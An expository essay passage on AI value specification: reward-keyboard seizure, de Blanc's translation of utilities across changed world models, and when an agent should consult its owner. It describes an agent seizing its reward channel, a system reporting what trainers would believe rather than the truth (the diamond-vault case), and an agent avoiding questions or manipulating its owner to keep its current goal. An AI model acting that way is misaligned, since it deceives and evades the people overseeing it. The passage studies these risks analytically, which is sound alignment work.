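Cohen and Hutter's agent receives its goal as a stream of rewards that its operators type on a keyboard, so it could satisfy that goal by seizing the keyboard. Cohen and Hutter argue informally that a pessimistic agent would also consider a model in which rewards depend on the operators' satisfaction, and so would leave the keyboard alone. But they say this argument isn't conclusive.

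de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, prefers to define the goal in terms of the world itself, because a reward is only a proxy for what the designers want. This creates a problem when the agent replaces its model. Suppose designers tell an agent to keep a room at a certain temperature and define temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts a quantum model that contains no clearly defined atoms, its goal no longer refers to anything in the model.

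De Blanc's solution is to translate each state of the new model into states of the old one. Let φ(t | s) be the probability with which new state s translates into old state t. The new utility is then

U_new(s) = Σ φ(t | s) × U_old(t).

To find φ, de Blanc also defines a translation in the opposite direction and chooses the pair that makes the two models agree most closely. If we translate a new state into the old model, predict the effect of an action there and translate the result back, we should get roughly what the new model predicts. The models should also predict similar sensor readings. De Blanc measures each mismatch by Kullback-Leibler divergence and minimizes the sum over both directions.

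He tested this on an agent that thinks it is in a corridor with four cells and wants to stand at the right end. It can move left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or in between. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells. Using a computer search, he found that each end of the new corridor should translate into the matching end of the old one, and the new middle cell into either of the old middle cells, with a probability of about 1/2 each. The agent still wants to stand at the right end, as most people would expect.

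But suppose the designers chose that cell because it had an electrical socket, three steps from the left end. In the old model, "the right end" and "three steps from the left end" were the same cell, so we can't determine from the old utility function which description mattered. In the new model they are different cells. De Blanc's method picks the right end because the agent's sensors can recognise it, and the method uses no information about the socket.

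The maintenance agent would have a worse problem when it learned that casings crack. A pump with a cracked casing gives the same kind of alarms as a pump with a worn valve, but it responds to a new valve like a pump whose valve was already sound. The method would have to compromise between these two resemblances, and the result could depend on how many other actions the agent has, because each action adds terms to the total.

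No compromise can represent a new kind of harm, because each new utility is an average of old ones. Stopping the pump has a loss of 30 in both of the agent's old states, so it will have a loss of 30 in every translated state. If stopping a cracked pump causes a flood with a loss of 10,000, the translated goal will still count the loss as 30.

De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it isn't computationally tractable for large models. Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein later used the term "ontology identification" for the general problem of finding the things a goal mentions inside a model the agent has learned for itself. A method for doing this would help the agent recognise a temperature or a valve in its new model, but it wouldn't determine the value of something the goal never mentioned.

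### Should the agent ask people?

The agent could ask its owner what the goal means in the new model. Suppose it thinks running a cracked pump is equally likely to cause a loss of 0 or 100 by the owner's standards, while stopping it causes a loss of 30. If the agent has to decide alone, it should stop the pump, because running it has an expected loss of 50. If it asks first, it will run the pump when the loss would be 0 and stop it when the loss would be 100, for an average loss of 15. Asking is therefore worthwhile if it adds a loss of less than 15.

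The agent has to notice that there is something to ask. LessWrong's *Ontological Crisis* warns that a change of model could go undetected until something goes wrong. An agent that uses de Blanc's method assigns a utility to every new state, so it may see no reason to consult anyone. The agent may also be too confident to ask. If it assigns a 3% chance to the cost of 100, the answer is worth 2.1, so it won't ask if contacting the owner costs 5.

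The owner also has to understand the question. De Blanc notes that programmers may be unable to understand a model that an agent has learned from experience. Asking about results instead of the model doesn't fully solve this. In 2021 Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu imagined an AI system guarding a diamond in a vault. If a thief puts a picture of the diamond in front of the camera, people watching the footage will think the diamond is safe. Suppose trainers reward the system for answering "Is the diamond there?" as they would. They can't tell whether the system is reporting what it knows or what they would believe, because the answers would be the same in every case they can judge. Cohen and Hutter similarly warn that a mentor supervising an agent may not recognise a sequence of actions that leads to disaster.

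An agent may also have a motive to avoid asking. Armstrong (2015) points out in *Motivated Value Selection* that an agent that learns its values while it works can let its current values influence what it learns. Suppose the agent values a running pump at 10 a day, and there is a 1/2 chance that asking will lead its owner to give it a new goal that would leave the pump idle. Judged by its present goal, asking loses an average of 5 a day. The agent would do better to keep quiet or to word the question so that the owner approves of what it already does. It has no such motive if it treats the answer as evidence about a goal it already has, as in the calculation that made asking worth 15. Designers who want the agent to consult people therefore have to make it uncertain about its goal from the start.

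The owner may have no ready answer even to an honest question they understand. Someone who has never thought about a new kind of harm may have no settled view of how bad it is, and may answer differently after seeing it. De Blanc suggests studying how people reinterpret their own values when their picture of the world changes.

Consulting people also takes time, and the agent has to do something while it waits. If it stops the pump at midnight and the owner replies at eight, the basement may have been filling with water all night.
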